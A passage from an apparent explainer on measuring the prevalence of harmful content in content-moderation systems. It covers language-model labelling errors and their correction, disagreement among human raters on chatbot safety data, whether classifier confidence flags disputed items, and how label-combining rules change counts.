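Even this system is too expensive for some purposes. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026) explains that a platform running hundreds of experiments at once can't label a separate sample for each. Dobi and colleagues instead learn from one labelled sample how scores translate into risk, then apply that relationship to each experiment's logs. The relationship would no longer hold if an experiment changed the scores that harmful content receives, so the method is risky for testing a new chat model or a new classifier.

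### When a model does the labelling

Pinterest could afford daily measurement only after it replaced most human labelling with a language model, which Dobi and colleagues say costs about 95% less. The model makes mistakes, and at low base rates its false positives do the most damage. If it recognises a share r of harmful items and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the measured prevalence is

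θ_L = r θ + f (1 − θ)

With a true prevalence of 0.1% and an f of 0.1%, about half of the measured violations are false.

The problem is worst in the lowest bin of the example. Suppose the labelling model has an r of 90% and an f of 0.1%. Of the 6,660 exchanges it labels there, it flags about one harmful exchange and seven harmless ones. The estimate for the bin is then about 1,120 harmful exchanges instead of 190, and the operator might conclude that the classifier misses far more harm than it does.

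The Rogan–Gladen correction, which Dobi and colleagues took from research on medical screening, solves the equation for the true prevalence:

θ = (θ_L − f) / (r − f)

The correction works only if the operator knows f very precisely. In the lowest bin, an error of 0.01 percentage points in f changes the corrected count by about 106 exchanges. Asking people to recheck the eight or so flagged exchanges is easier and removes nearly all of the false positives. Rechecking doesn't recover the harm that the labelling model missed, so people also need to check a random sample of the exchanges that the model labelled harmless.

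Before Pinterest launches a metric, it compares the model's labels with the majority of three human labels. After launch, it sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. It applies the correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes the reference set used for these checks, which the company's policy experts label. Dobi and colleagues report that the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy. Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the remaining errors matter.

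### Who decides what counts as harmful

Human labels are also uncertain when raters disagree. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected an unusually large number of ratings for 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. They recruited 123 raters in the United States and dropped 19 for careless work, which left 104 ratings for each conversation.

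The majority label from these raters differed from a trust and safety expert's label on 34% of the conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. Switching from the expert's labels to the majority's would lower the measured share of unsafe conversations by 26 percentage points. With 104 ratings per conversation, chance explains little of this disagreement. The two groups applied different standards, so adding raters from either group wouldn't have removed it. Ordinary traffic would contain fewer disputed cases than these deliberately provocative conversations.

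Language models also disagree about safety labels. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of samples from BeaverTails, a safety data set. Models from the same family also disagreed. When a vendor updates the model that labels a prevalence sample, the prevalence estimate could change by more than its confidence interval suggests.

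### Whether low confidence finds disputed cases

If the classifier had low confidence on exactly the items that divide people, escalation would send those items to human reviewers. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested whether it does, using 142,658 online comments from the Civil Comments data set, which records the share of raters who called each comment toxic. A decision-only judge from an unnamed vendor scored all the comments.

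The judge's confidence was almost unrelated to disagreement among the raters. Its uncertainty identified the most disputed quarter of the comments with an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The judge gave one sarcastic comment a score of 0.96, although only 30% of raters had called it toxic.

Classifiers built to detect toxicity did better than the decision-only judge. On 435 comments that several models scored, the AUROC was 0.75 for Google's Perspective and 0.56 for the judge. Perspective had an advantage because its training data included Civil Comments, but a version of the open classifier Detoxify trained on other comments also did better than the judge, at 0.65. Whether low confidence marks disputed items therefore depends on the classifier, and an operator has to check this using several ratings per item.

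Yadav's partial remedy for the judge was to have it also answer, in the same call, separate questions about insults, threats, obscenity and three other kinds of toxicity. Averaging its uncertainty across these six answers identified the disputed comments with an AUROC of 0.75 on the full set. The method failed on a set of hate speech from another platform (AUROC 0.52), probably because the six questions no longer matched what people disagreed about.

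Yet the judge's ordinary confidence was the better signal for reducing the penalty from wrong decisions. Yadav set a penalty of 5 for leaving up a toxic comment, 1 for removing a harmless one and 0.5 for asking a person, and used the share of raters who said "toxic" as the probability of harm. If half of the raters call a comment toxic, removing it has an expected penalty of 0.5, the same as review, so review gains nothing. If one rater in six does, leaving it up and removing it both have an expected penalty of 0.83, and review lowers that by 0.33. Review therefore lowers the penalty most on comments that a large majority considers harmless.

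The judge's confidence scores happened to suit these costs because they were too high. At a score of 0.5, only 24% of raters called the comment toxic, which is close to the one in six at which review reduces expected cost the most. Yadav warns that this match could disappear with other costs or after recalibration, and recommends ranking items by expected cost when calibrated scores are available. The operator needs a separate signal to find disputed comments.

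Confidence scores don't flag every item that people disagree about. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026), a study of image classification, separates out the images on which several models all agree but people don't. No rule based on the models' confidence can find these. An operator can find similar exchanges only by having more than one rater label each exchange in a random sample of those the classifier confidently passed.

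### Why more review can't settle a vague policy

Suppose the lowest bin in the example also contains 1,000 borderline exchanges. The policy doesn't settle whether they are harmful, and each rater has a 30% chance of calling any one of them harmful. How many of them the operator adds to the 190 clear cases depends on the rule for combining the raters' labels.

| Rule for calling an exchange harmful | Borderline exchanges counted as harmful |
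|---|---|
| One rater decides | 300 |
| Majority of three | 216 |
| Any of three | 657 |
| All three agree | 27 |

More labels narrow the confidence interval around the estimate a rule produces, but they can't show which rule is right. The small audit of Jev's confident passes had the same problem.

Dobi and colleagues found that day-to-day changes in the figure often come more from unclear cases and shifts in topic than from sampling error. In their experience, a larger sample doesn't make the figure more convincing when label quality is the limiting factor. When violating items with many views keep appearing in the sample, Pinterest's experts decide whether each one shows a gap in the policy, a new kind of abuse or a mistake by the labelling model. If it is a policy gap, they rewrite the policy and the model's instructions.

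Rewriting the policy also changes what the metric counts, much as new labelling practices changed Meta's figures for violent content. Pinterest relabels some old samples under the new policy to compare figures from before and after the change.
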